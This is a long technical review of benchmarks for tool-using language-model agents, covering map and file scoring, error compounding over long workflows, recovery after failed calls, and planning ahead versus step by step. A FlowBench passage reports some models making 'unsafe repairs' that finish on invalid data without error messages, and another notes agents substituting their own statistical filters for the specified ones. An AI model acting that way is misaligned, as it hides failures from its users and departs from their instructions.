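| Model | Base agent | ReAct | Fixed plan | Combined |
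|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.6 | 78.1 | 1.9 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 3.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 55.6 | 3.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini | 66.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.8 | 36.9 | 3.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |

Adding structure around a model doesn't always improve its maps. Compared with ReAct, the combined design improved the maps of six models but made Gemini's much worse. Compared with the base agent, it lowered the map scores of three models (Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B). ReAct lowered them too, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a major improvement for every model.

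Gemini may have declined because the plan led it to a worse sequence of steps, although Yu and colleagues don't investigate the cause. With the combined design instead of ReAct, its in-order score fell from 67.7 to 58.2 and its exact match score from 48.9 to 30.5, while its PEA fell by only 2.3 points.

Claude's results also show that PEA can't replace checking the map. Its PEA fell from 54.2 with ReAct to 46.1 in the combined design, but its map score rose slightly. Some arguments can differ from the reference without ruining the map, and the agent may also have found other settings that worked.

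### How reliable are the map scores?

*GeoAgentBench* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in its text but Claude 3.5 and Gemini-1.5 in its tables, so it isn't clear which generation of each model produced these results. That makes them poor evidence about any particular version, but they can still be used to compare designs if each label refers to the same model throughout.

The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. GPT-4o's improvement from 55.6 with ReAct to 59.1 in the combined design equals about two additional perfect maps. Yu and colleagues report a margin with each score, but it reflects only how much the judge's three scores for the same maps differed, not how much the results would change if the agent repeated the tasks or attempted a different set.

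There is also only one judge, and GPT-4o is among the models it judges. Its scores varied by at most 3.5 points between rounds, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. In the Helsinki example, Run A's map could wrongly include a few neighbourhoods and still look so similar to the reference that the judge misses the error in every round.

Model judges can be far less consistent than this. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four families of tool-calling benchmarks. On one, LiveMCPBench, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. With a judge this inconsistent, a difference of a few points between two agent designs would not show which is better.

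These problems affect the small differences in GeoAgentBench much more than the large one. Neither judging error nor the choice of tasks could plausibly explain a fall from 55.6 to 3.7, especially since a similar fall occurs with every model that makes reasonable maps under ReAct.

### Checking the output file itself

A benchmark doesn't need a judge if it can compare the agent's data with a known correct file. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to do this for 349 spatial-analysis tasks, allowing only small numerical differences. (GeoAgentBench is a different benchmark.) The tasks come from questions that professionals asked on an online forum, but use new places and datasets so that the agent can't find a published answer.

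In July 2026, Pothuri and colleagues ran six newer models in the same ReAct loop. The agents covered 68% to 83% of the required types of operation but completed only 12% to 33% of the tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest at 32.7%. The gap between tool use and results therefore isn't just a weakness of old models or a product of GPT-4o's judgement.

They also classified 1,381 unsuccessful runs, some of which had more than one problem:

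| Problem | Share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|
| A required operation was missing | 28.3% |
| The operations were in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| All required operations were in a valid order, but the output was wrong | 14.1% |
| The agent used the wrong tool | 13.4% |
| The agent never wrote the required file | 9.9% |
| A parameter or formula was wrong | 7.8% |

Missing and misplaced steps were the most common problems, and they can make the result badly wrong while barely lowering a sequence score. A typical ordering error was calculating the slope of the land before changing the grid's resolution instead of after. The agent used the right tools, but the slopes came out wrong.

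In 14.1% of runs, the agent called a valid sequence of tools but produced a wrong output, and the tool names don't show why. Wrong arguments are an obvious possible cause, so the 7.8% attributed to parameters and formulas may be too low. An unsuitable distance or coordinate system is harder to spot in a list of calls than a missing operation.

Experts had marked in advance which tasks contained common traps. Agents succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks with mismatched coordinate systems, compared with about 28% of the others. They succeeded on only 15.2% of the tasks with faulty shapes, such as polygons that cross themselves. Many tasks contain several traps, so these differences don't isolate the effect of any one trap.

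Despite the large gap, the two measures ranked the models in almost the same order. The correlation between the share of operations covered and the share of tasks completed was 0.99, though with only six models. A sequence score can be useful for comparing models in the same harness even when it greatly overstates how often they succeed.

A strict comparison of files can understate how well an agent did. Terrain and water-flow tasks had the second-lowest success rate but the highest score for closeness to the correct output, because many results were just outside the permitted range. Whether such a result is useful depends on what someone needs it for.

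### When a valid detour costs points

Sequence scores can also be too low. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Semantic Complementary Tool Retrieval for Remote Sensing Agents*, tested ways to give an agent a shortlist of relevant tools instead of a whole library. They used 996 tasks from GeoPlan-bench, whose references average more than ten calls, and compared sequences with a formula that divides by the longer of the two:

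$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|\text{LCS}(T, T^*)|}{\max(|T|, |T^*|)}.$$

Every extra call therefore lowers the similarity score once the agent's sequence is longer than the reference. Run B, with its harmless check, would score 6/7, or 0.86, instead of the 1.00 it gets from GeoAgentBench's in-order formula. If the agent made six such checks, its score would fall to 0.50, even though the map would still be right.

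The best retrieval method scored only 0.32 for similarity overall and 0.35 on the simplest tasks. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the low scores. ReAct agents explore and correct themselves, which adds tool calls. Many tasks have several valid workflows, but the benchmark compares the agent with just one. In a long task, one early departure from that workflow can greatly shorten the matching sequence.

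The first two reasons are convincing. The third applies better to exact match than to LCS. An LCS allows gaps, so one early departure removes only one step from the match unless it also changes later calls.

About half of the shortfall in similarity comes from reference tools that the agent never called, and the rest from extra calls or a different order. On average, the agent called 65% of the reference tools, and the shortlist contained only 75% of them. If the agent had called that 65% in the right order and made no extra calls, its similarity would have been about 0.65. Extra calls alone would lower that to the actual 0.32 only if the agent made roughly twice as many calls as the reference.

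GeoPlan-bench can't show how many of those differences were harmless, because it has no way to check a final product. Wang and colleagues defend scoring only the process by arguing that errors in a remote-sensing workflow inevitably lead to flawed outputs. Even if they do, a workflow can differ from the reference without containing an error.

In an audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed 496 runs and disagreed with the official benchmark result in 92 of them (18.5%). One cause was "trajectory lock-in", in which the scoring program accepts only the expected path. Other causes were incorrect reference answers and judges that credited the agent with work it hadn't done.

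Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, first checks facts about the outcome, such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. A model then judges only what these checks can't cover, such as the quality of a message to the user, and it can't overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time, though on different tasks from those in the audit. The same approach would work for maps only if the checks covered the data inside the file, since all three Helsinki runs would pass a check that the map exists.

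## Why do agents fail more often as workflows get longer?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. It then completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the agent completes ten steps about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36% of the time. If it also notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the formula becomes

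$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

Repairing half the errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5%. The agent then completes ten steps 78% of the time and twenty steps 60% of the time, so it can complete about twice as many steps with the same chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to find the length at which success drops to one half:

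$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If steps fail independently and any error fails the workflow, an agent that gets 95% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 14-step workflow. An agent that gets 99% right has the same chance at about 69 steps. Two agents that perform almost equally on single tool calls can therefore have very different success rates on long workflows.

### Success by task length in four sciences

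*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and a benchmark, SciAgentBench, with 259 tasks in these fields. In one task, the agent must find which of four molecules scores lowest on a formula that combines two measures of shape. The agent converts the molecules' names into a notation the tools can read, leaves a parameter out of a tool call, gets an error message, corrects the call and picks the right molecule.

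The agents work in a ReAct-style loop. Each task has an average of 4.4 sub-questions, and the agent succeeds only if it gets all of them right.

| | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 54 | 126 | 79 |
| Average of 19 models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 57.1% | 22.6% | 4.6% |

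The average includes two small models that Shen and colleagues trained. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern is still worth explaining.

### Does the fall show poor planning?

Agents succeed less often as workflows get longer, but that isn't good evidence for Shen and colleagues' conclusion that current models don't understand how scientific tools depend on one another. The conclusion may still be true.

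A rough estimate, which Shen and colleagues don't make, shows why. Suppose that all the short tasks took exactly three steps. An average success rate of 47.4% then implies that the models got each step right with probability $0.474^{1/3} \approx 0.78$. At eight steps, compounding alone predicts

$$0.78^8 \approx 0.14,$$

or 14%, close to the observed 16.4%. At five steps it predicts 29%, and the observed figure for four to seven steps is 28.0%.

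The estimate assumes that steps are equally hard in short and long tasks and that errors are independent. It also depends on how many steps the tasks take. If the short tasks averaged two steps, the prediction for eight steps would be 5%, and many of the long tasks presumably take more than eight. Both changes would lower the prediction and make the agents look better than compounding predicts, so the averages give no sign that planning gets worse with length. Planning errors could still be common, because an agent can fail a step by choosing the wrong action, and the per-step success rate of 0.78 reflects those failures too.

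Some models don't fit the estimate. At eight steps, the same calculation predicts 24% for GPT-5 and 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, but GPT-5 scored 34.6% and the Qwen model 4.6%. Their scores on the short tasks were less than two points apart, so something other than short-task reliability must explain the gap.

SciAgentBench is also a fairly weak test of planning, because the sub-questions already divide up the problem, and the agent is given only the tools relevant to its task and is prompted to write a plan before acting. The number of steps in a task doesn't exactly match the number of tool calls that could go wrong. GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls per task, although about four fifths of the tasks take at least four steps, so it must have done some of the work without tools. Models still averaged 23.3% without any tools, compared with 28.3% with them.

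### What agents do after an error

The second formula suggests one way that GPT-5 and the Qwen model could differ, which is in how many errors they repair. Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 failed actions and calculated four rates:

| Name | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | How often the model changes its next action at all | 32.9% |
| Tuning | How often a retry with the same tool and new arguments works | 6.6% |
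| Switching | How often a change of tool or strategy works | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | How often the model avoids repeating the same action and failing again | 35.7% |

The formulas in the paper's appendix define "tuning" and "switching" as the success rates of these repair attempts, not how often models make them. The models usually repeated the failed action unchanged, and when they did change something, it rarely worked.

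If a single model had all four of these rates, its next action would fix only about 5% to 8% of its errors. In the example at the start, fixing 8% of errors instead of none raises success over ten steps from 60% to just 62%. This estimate is rough because the rates summarise many models and an agent may fix an error several steps later.

Stronger models recover from mistakes more often. Claude Sonnet 4 followed a mistake with a correct action 40% of the time at steps 2 and 3, 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. Shen and colleagues interpret the drop as a difficult phase in the middle of long tasks, but such large swings could also come from the small number of errors at each stage. The recovery rate of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. That model averaged 16.55 tool calls per task, almost five times as many as GPT-5, and often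 called similar tools again without getting new information.

A training experiment gives better evidence that recovery matters. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,074 trajectories, some of which included a failed call followed by a corrected one. The model's success rate on short tasks hardly changed, from 44.4% to 45.5%, but on tasks of eight or more steps it rose from 7.0% to 20.3%. Overall, the model gained 6.7 points, compared with 3.2 when the training trajectories contained no errors, so examples of recovery seem to account for about half of the overall gain.

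### Do later steps go worse than earlier ones?

When one wrong answer fails the whole task, longer tasks have lower scores even if every step is as reliable as the first. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) avoids this by scoring each step separately and averaging the results. Its 97 tasks follow published biology studies from raw data to a scientific result, and the slowest agent took an average of 3.6 hours per task. Each task is a graph of subtasks, with 662 subtasks across the benchmark. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a single session and keeps its earlier files.

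The agents were less reliable after the first subtask. For all 14 combinations of model and harness, the average score fell by 0.06 to 0.12 points from the first subtask to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, and later scores almost always stayed below the first. Every combination also did worse on subtasks that build on earlier answers than on those that don't.

The subtasks divide up the work for the agent, so poor planning of the whole workflow can't explain this. Wrong answers to earlier subtasks are a likely cause, but the later subtasks are also different questions and may be harder. Evaluators would have to give the agent correct answers to the earlier subtasks to separate these two explanations, much as GTA's step-by-step mode supplies a correct history.

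In many failures, the agent did not follow the subtask's instructions. In every combination, the most common problem was a list with far too many or far too few results. Some agents, for instance, applied their own statistical filters instead of the ones specified.

In a second mode, the harness alerts the agent when an answer scores below 0.7 and allows up to three attempts. This raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, and the best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode harness, went from 0.57 to 0.67. But excluding multiple-choice subtasks, where agents could guess, the share of subtasks that reached 0.7 rose only from 15–24% to 22–34%. Even when agents knew an answer was wrong, they raised only about a tenth of the failed ones to 0.7, so noticing errors is only part of the difficulty.

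Running out of steps doesn't seem to be a major cause of failure, at least in data science. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), agents did much better on tasks with one stage than on those with several, but raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%.

### Giving the agent a correct plan

Giving the agent the plan is a more direct test of whether poor planning causes the failures. If the agent still fails, at least part of the cause is how it carries out the plan.

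Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't need to make a plan, because the words provide it, or know anything that isn't in the dictionary.

Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have been free of mistakes at that point. The model's accuracy per turn must therefore have fallen, even though the task required no planning.

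To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further the more wrong totals they put into the history. Past mistakes make new ones more likely, so errors aren't independent in this case.

These models had to answer without reasoning first. Models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by the planted mistakes and completed many more steps. When given the whole list of words at once, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. So when current agents fail at workflows of ten or twenty steps, the cause is probably what each scientific step requires rather than simple bookkeeping.

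*FlowBench* tests how agents handle bioinformatics tasks when the user supplies only the method. Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of the company Entelo Bio built it to score planning, recovery from faults and interpretation of results separately, and ran it on 23 models. Some planning prompts name the tools to use, while others describe only the data and the goal, such as a table of the genes whose activity differs between treated and untreated samples.

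In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Cribbs reports that most models produced a valid plan nearly every time when the prompts named the tools. Without the tool names, every model passed only 44% to 57% of the prompts, even though the most expensive model cost about 800 times as much to run as the cheapest. The models had much more trouble choosing a suitable method than putting known tools in order.

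Cribbs sees this as a limit that larger models won't overcome. However, a plan passes only if it matches one of the toolchains that the designers registered in advance, and all 23 models failed one group of prompts because they chose a toolchain that didn't match. Since every model failed this way, the designers may have left out a valid method. *FlowBench* also doesn't compare short workflows with long ones, so it can't show whether choosing the method becomes a bigger problem as workflows get longer.

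*CompMat-Bench* (2026), in materials science, has a design that could show this. It includes 94 single tasks and eight workflows made by chaining such tasks together. Each has one prompt with full guidance on the method and another that leaves out guidance the grader doesn't check. Let $S$ be the success rate on single tasks and $W$ the rate on workflows, with full ($f$) or reduced ($r$) guidance. Then

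$$(W_f - W_r) - (S_f - S_r)$$

measures how much more the guidance helps on a workflow than on a single task. A large positive value would suggest that long work is hard partly because the agent has to choose the methods itself. If success fell just as much with full guidance, carrying out the steps would be the more likely problem.

The comparison is imperfect. For 42 of the single tasks, the two prompts are identical because there was no such guidance to remove. Workflows also differ from single tasks in more than length, because the agent has to run every calculation itself, without the precomputed results available for single tasks. And with eight workflows, one success or failure moves the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

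*MatToolBench* (2026) removes workflow instructions in a similar way. Some of its tasks require a figure made in the plotting program OriginPro, usually by running a script in the program's built-in code editor. Removing the script template mostly made the agents' figures look worse. When the instructions were removed as well, the agents often clicked through menus instead of using the editor, and they produced fewer files. Here the agents lacked one fact about the software, which is a different problem from being unable to put steps in order.

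Evaluators can also supply correct data instead of a plan. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts each of its 394 problems with single-cell data prepared up to the point just before one step of the analysis. Models got 29% to 53% of these right. Later work by the same group, LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, tested whole analyses from raw data, and the best systems passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). The questions and models differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of length. Still, an agent that gets each step right 53% of the time would complete two steps only 28% of the time, so compounding could easily produce a gap of this size.

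### Planting a known fault

The compounding formula assumes that any unrepaired error ruins the result. Evaluators can test this by introducing an error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces a correct argument with a wrong one that the tool still accepts, and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. In the Helsinki example, this would mean changing only the coordinate system and checking how often the final map is wrong. The difference in success rate between the two sets of runs is the damage done by that error. Without the clean runs, evaluators might blame the error for failures that would have happened anyway.

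For ToolMaze's silent faults, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write false results and told it to make them obvious to a human or AI reader, though not absurd. Agents still rarely recovered from them. Warning the agent that tools might fail raised success rates only slightly, from 37.0% to 42.0% for GLM-5.1 and from 26.5% to 28.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

When a fault can't be repaired, the agent should stop. *FlowBench* includes damaged and empty data files, and counts a repair as unsafe if the workflow finishes without an error message but the data remain invalid. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly refused to continue in 75% of cases and made no unsafe repairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and o3 made unsafe repairs in half of the cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did so in 42%. These percentages could come from as few as 12 runs per model, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

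Unsafe repairs are especially harmful in a long workflow because the agent replaces an error message it could have acted on with bad data that looks normal, and every later step builds on that data. The same models always declined to answer questions about results when the evidence was insufficient, so they can recognise when to stop in one setting but fail to do so in another.

An agent can also do well on long workflows without checking much. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) has ten complete bioinformatics tasks. On clean inputs, the best agents had high success rates on the standard pipelines. The evaluators then corrupted files, added decoy files and padded the instructions with irrelevant text. Under these conditions, the agents chose files on superficial grounds and did little to check their inputs, which suggests that their earlier success had depended partly on the inputs being clean.

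*SSCBench* (2026) points out that even when two runs have the same planted fault and the same outcome, the agents may have had different information. Suppose a faulty tool reports twice the true area of a lake, and two agents both give the wrong area in their answers. After using the tool, one agent opened an official record with the correct figure, while the other never saw anything that contradicted the tool. Only the first agent overlooked evidence of the error, but an evaluator who looks only at outcomes would count both as the same failure to recover.

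### Following one simulation from input to answer

Geochemists use the program PHREEQC to simulate the chemistry of water, such as its acidity after a reaction. It always produces the same output from the same input and database, so researchers can trace where an agent went wrong. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 multiple-choice questions that require a simulation. To answer each one, the agent writes an input file, runs the program, finds the relevant value in the output and chooses one of four answers.

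Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the simulator. The simulator helped all five of the stronger models, but with it each model also got between 10 and 32 questions wrong that it had answered correctly on its own. They conclude that adding a tool always has drawbacks as well as benefits.

Luck is a better explanation for most of these losses. Without the simulator, the models got only 27% to 42% right, not much better than the 31.5% they would have got by always choosing the most common letter. If those correct answers were mostly guesses, the agent with the simulator should do about equally well on questions the model had previously got right and on those it had got wrong. The published counts allow this comparison:

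| Model | Previously right: still right with the simulator | Previously wrong: now right with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 of 84 (83%) | 97 of 116 (84%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 of 74 (86%) | 104 of 126 (83%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 of 54 (65%) | 110 of 146 (75%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 55 (56%) | 77 of 145 (53%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 of 78 (59%) | 62 of 122 (51%) |

The two rates are close for most of the models. A correct answer without the simulator was therefore weak evidence that the model knew the answer, and the "lost" questions mainly show how often the agent fails at simulations in general.

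In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, the same group (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) located the failures more precisely. They first rechecked the 200 questions and discarded 42 as defective, for example because units were missing or the value depended on the solver's settings. They then reran all 11,007 simulations from the agents' logs and checked whether the agent in each run computed the correct value, whether it saw that value if it had computed it, and whether it answered correctly if it had seen it.

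They also varied how the agent received the simulator's report. It either got the text directly or got a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted:

| Agent | Computed the value | Saw it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.2, report text | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
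| GPT-5.2, table of contents and told to use the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The success rates of these stages multiply, as in the opening formula, but some stages are much harder than others. GPT-5.2's biggest problem was setting up the right simulation.

The lower rates at the end have a more unusual cause, which is that agents often don't read PHREEQC's report. They can ask PHREEQC to write chosen values to a second file, which has more digits than the report. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut the number to 2.750 and chose the wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 had only the table of contents, it didn't open the report in 60% of its runs. The weaker models often hadn't tried to find their way around the long reports, although Zhang and colleagues' first paper had blamed an inability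 to do so.

To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued each run both with the report text and with the table of contents. It got 71.2% right with the report text and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling it to round correctly didn't help. Telling it to take the value from the report nearly eliminated the mistakes at the last stage, but it still computed the correct value in only 63% of its runs.

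## Do agents do better by planning ahead or by deciding one step at a time?

On well-defined questions about databases and documents, agents that plan ahead are about as accurate as agents that decide one step at a time, and they usually use fewer tokens. There is less evidence for science tasks. Some differences that appear to come from planning are due to whether the agent could replan or what it knew about its tools.

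This matters for benchmarks because most of them run every model in a single agent design. Suppose that model $m$ in design $d$ gets the score

$$S_{m,d} = \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{m,d},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's ability, $\beta_d$ is how much the design helps or hurts every model, and $\gamma_{m,d}$ is how well the design suits this particular model. The difference between two models in the same design is then

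$$S_{1,d} - S_{2,d} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1,d} - \gamma_{2,d}).$$

$\beta_d$ cancels, so a design that handicaps all models equally gives a fair comparison between them. The $\gamma$ terms don't cancel, and a benchmark with only one design can't separate them from ability. If a test requires a ReAct trace, or a complete plan before any tool runs, the difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how well that design suits each model.

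### The same prompt with two planning horizons

Otani and colleagues tried to vary only the planning horizon, the number of steps an agent plans before it acts. They prompted the model to generate either the entire plan or one action at a time, keeping the tools, worked examples and output format the same. Each agent could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

The upfront planner wrote a new plan only when a call failed or returned no valid result. Many earlier studies gave upfront planners no way to replan, so they compared an agent that could recover from errors with one that couldn't. We can learn little about planning horizon from that comparison.

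The questions came from five datasets:

- KQA Pro: 929 questions about part of Wikidata, with 27 tools
- GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ: 1,115 questions in total about Freebase, an older public database of facts, with seven tools
- HotpotQA: 1,000 tasks that each combine one to five questions about Wikipedia, with one tool for searching and one for reasoning

A typical GrailQA question asks which film with a certain actor runs for less than 60 minutes, and the agent has to turn it into a chain of lookups and filters. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs, with planning ahead on the left of each pair and step by step on the right:

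| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 0.804 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.912 | 0.834 / 0.848 | 0.908 / 0.870 |
| GrailQA | 0.725 / 0.726 | 0.804 / 0.782 | 0.722 / 0.740 | 0.845 / 0.691 |
| WebQSP | 0.751 / 0.729 | 0.771 / 0.759 | 0.780 / 0.784 | 0.815 / 0.799 |
| GraphQ | 0.535 / 0.540 | 0.704 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.594 | 0.749 / 0.577 |
| HotpotQA | 0.572 / 0.604 | 0.605 / 0.593 | 0.517 / 0.615 | 0.545 / 0.519 |

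In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the scores for planning ahead and deciding one step at a time are less than 0.04 apart. In the other three, Gemini-3-Flash did much better by planning ahead on GrailQA and GraphQ, and Qwen3-235B did much better step by step on HotpotQA.

In a regression by Otani and colleagues that accounts for each question's complexity, two of the four models did significantly better on HotpotQA when deciding step by step. For Qwen3-235B, the odds of a right answer to a question of average complexity were about 1.6 times as high. Their conclusion that they found no statistical evidence of an advantage for deciding step by step is therefore slightly too strong. They don't explain why HotpotQA is an exception. One possibility is that the best wording for a search depends on what the last search returned, whereas a database lookup has a fixed form.

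### Do complicated questions need more checking?

It seems natural that a long chain of dependent calls would favour an agent that checks each result. The regression tests this idea. Leaving out some control variables, it is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_d d + \beta_b b + \beta_s s + \beta_{ds}\,ds + \beta_{bs}\,bs.$$

Here $d$ and $b$ are the depth and breadth of the question's graph, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $s$ is 1 for a step-by-step agent and 0 for an upfront planner. The last two coefficients show whether complexity hurts one type of agent more than the other.

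Greater depth and breadth made almost every model less accurate, both when it planned ahead and when it decided step by step. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, one standard deviation of extra depth multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.52 when it planned ahead and by 0.41 when it went step by step. Of the 24 coefficients for such differences across all models and datasets, seven are significant, including this one. Six of the seven favour planning ahead, and one favours deciding step by step.

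Otani and colleagues also tested stricter tools. The database tools normally accept an approximate name, such as `employees` when the database has `employee_counts`. In the harder version, they accepted only the exact name, and the document search returned only its top result instead of ten. Accuracy usually fell by a similar amount whether agents planned ahead or decided step by step, but again there were exceptions in both directions. On GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell by 0.178 when it decided step by step and by 0.078 when it planned ahead. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 0.067 when it planned ahead and rose by 0.014 when it decided step by step.

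### Where the extra tokens come from

A step-by-step agent receives the instructions, tool descriptions and worked examples again before every call. An upfront planner receives them once, and once more for each new plan. If an agent makes $T$ calls, the upfront planner replans $R$ times, and the growing history is short enough to ignore, then

$$\frac{\text{input tokens, step by step}}{\text{input tokens, planning ahead}} \approx \frac{T}{1+R}.$$

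With five calls and one replan, the ratio is 2.5. This is also the median of the 20 ratios that Otani and colleagues measured, which range from 1.3 to 4.7. They found the largest savings on KQA Pro, where the prompt has to describe 27 tools.

The saving in money may be smaller, since many providers charge less for input they have already processed. Planning ahead increased output tokens for the three non-reasoning models, though output was a small part of the total. Otani and colleagues write that it reduced output for both of their reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, but their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini.

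### Repeating a call that has just failed

Some step-by-step agents got stuck. These are the shares of tasks in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least twice:

| | Planning ahead | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, HotpotQA | 5.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 6.3% | 39.5% |

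When the search tool returned only its top result, Gemini-3-Flash's rates on HotpotQA rose to 13.9% and 66.9%. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B rarely repeated a call in either style.

In one task, Gemini-3-Flash had to find out which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. Its searches about the first director failed. The step-by-step agent eventually repeated an earlier search word for word. The upfront planner wrote a new plan after each failure, turned to the second director, and reworded its searches.

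Otani and colleagues conjecture that the difference has two causes. An upfront planner reconsiders only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to make a shortsighted retry. It must also write out all the remaining steps, which may lead it to change its approach and not just the next call.

The conjecture fits GrailQA and GraphQ, where Gemini-3-Flash often repeated calls and lost a lot of accuracy. It fits HotpotQA less well, because Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini each repeated calls on roughly four in ten tasks but were only 0.026 and 0.012 less accurate, respectively, than when they planned ahead. Many of the repeats seem to have wasted tokens without preventing a correct answer. A harness could also block a call identical to one that just failed, so the repetition may be a fault in a particular loop rather than a limit of deciding step by step.

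### ReAct and plain tool calling in the laboratory sciences

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares agent designs in chemistry and materials science. It introduces Corral, a test framework with environments for molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The choice between ReAct and plain tool calling made little difference. Performance depended much more on how well the tools fitted the task, and neither design could make up for a poor fit.

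The measure of fit was embedding similarity, which is how close the descriptions of the tools and the task are when converted to vectors. This measure is rough because a tool's description can resemble the task's wording even if the tool can't do the job. With only four environments, it is also hard to tell whether well-matched tools raised the scores or the tasks that had them were easier anyway.

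ReAct and plain tool calling both decide one step at a time, so comparing them doesn't test whether planning ahead works better. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls in one stream of text, and the harness has to extract the calls. In plain tool calling, the model returns the tool's name and arguments through an interface made for tool calls.

The full study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. It first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate test questions, then fitted a statistical model to see what predicted success on the tasks. Of the variation that the statistical model could explain, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the environment and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the choice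 between ReAct and tool calling for 1.5%.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the language model determines performance and the agent design matters only marginally. Their detailed scores show that this is true for two of the three models. These are simple averages over the 17 combinations of environment and difficulty in their results:

| | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
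| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, almost always failed with ReAct. On a task that requires building a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface, it scored 0.00 with ReAct and 1.00 with tool calling. Formatting is probably the cause, since 41% of its runs contained malformed output, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ríos-García and colleagues left such output unrepaired so that they could test every model in the same minimal set-up.

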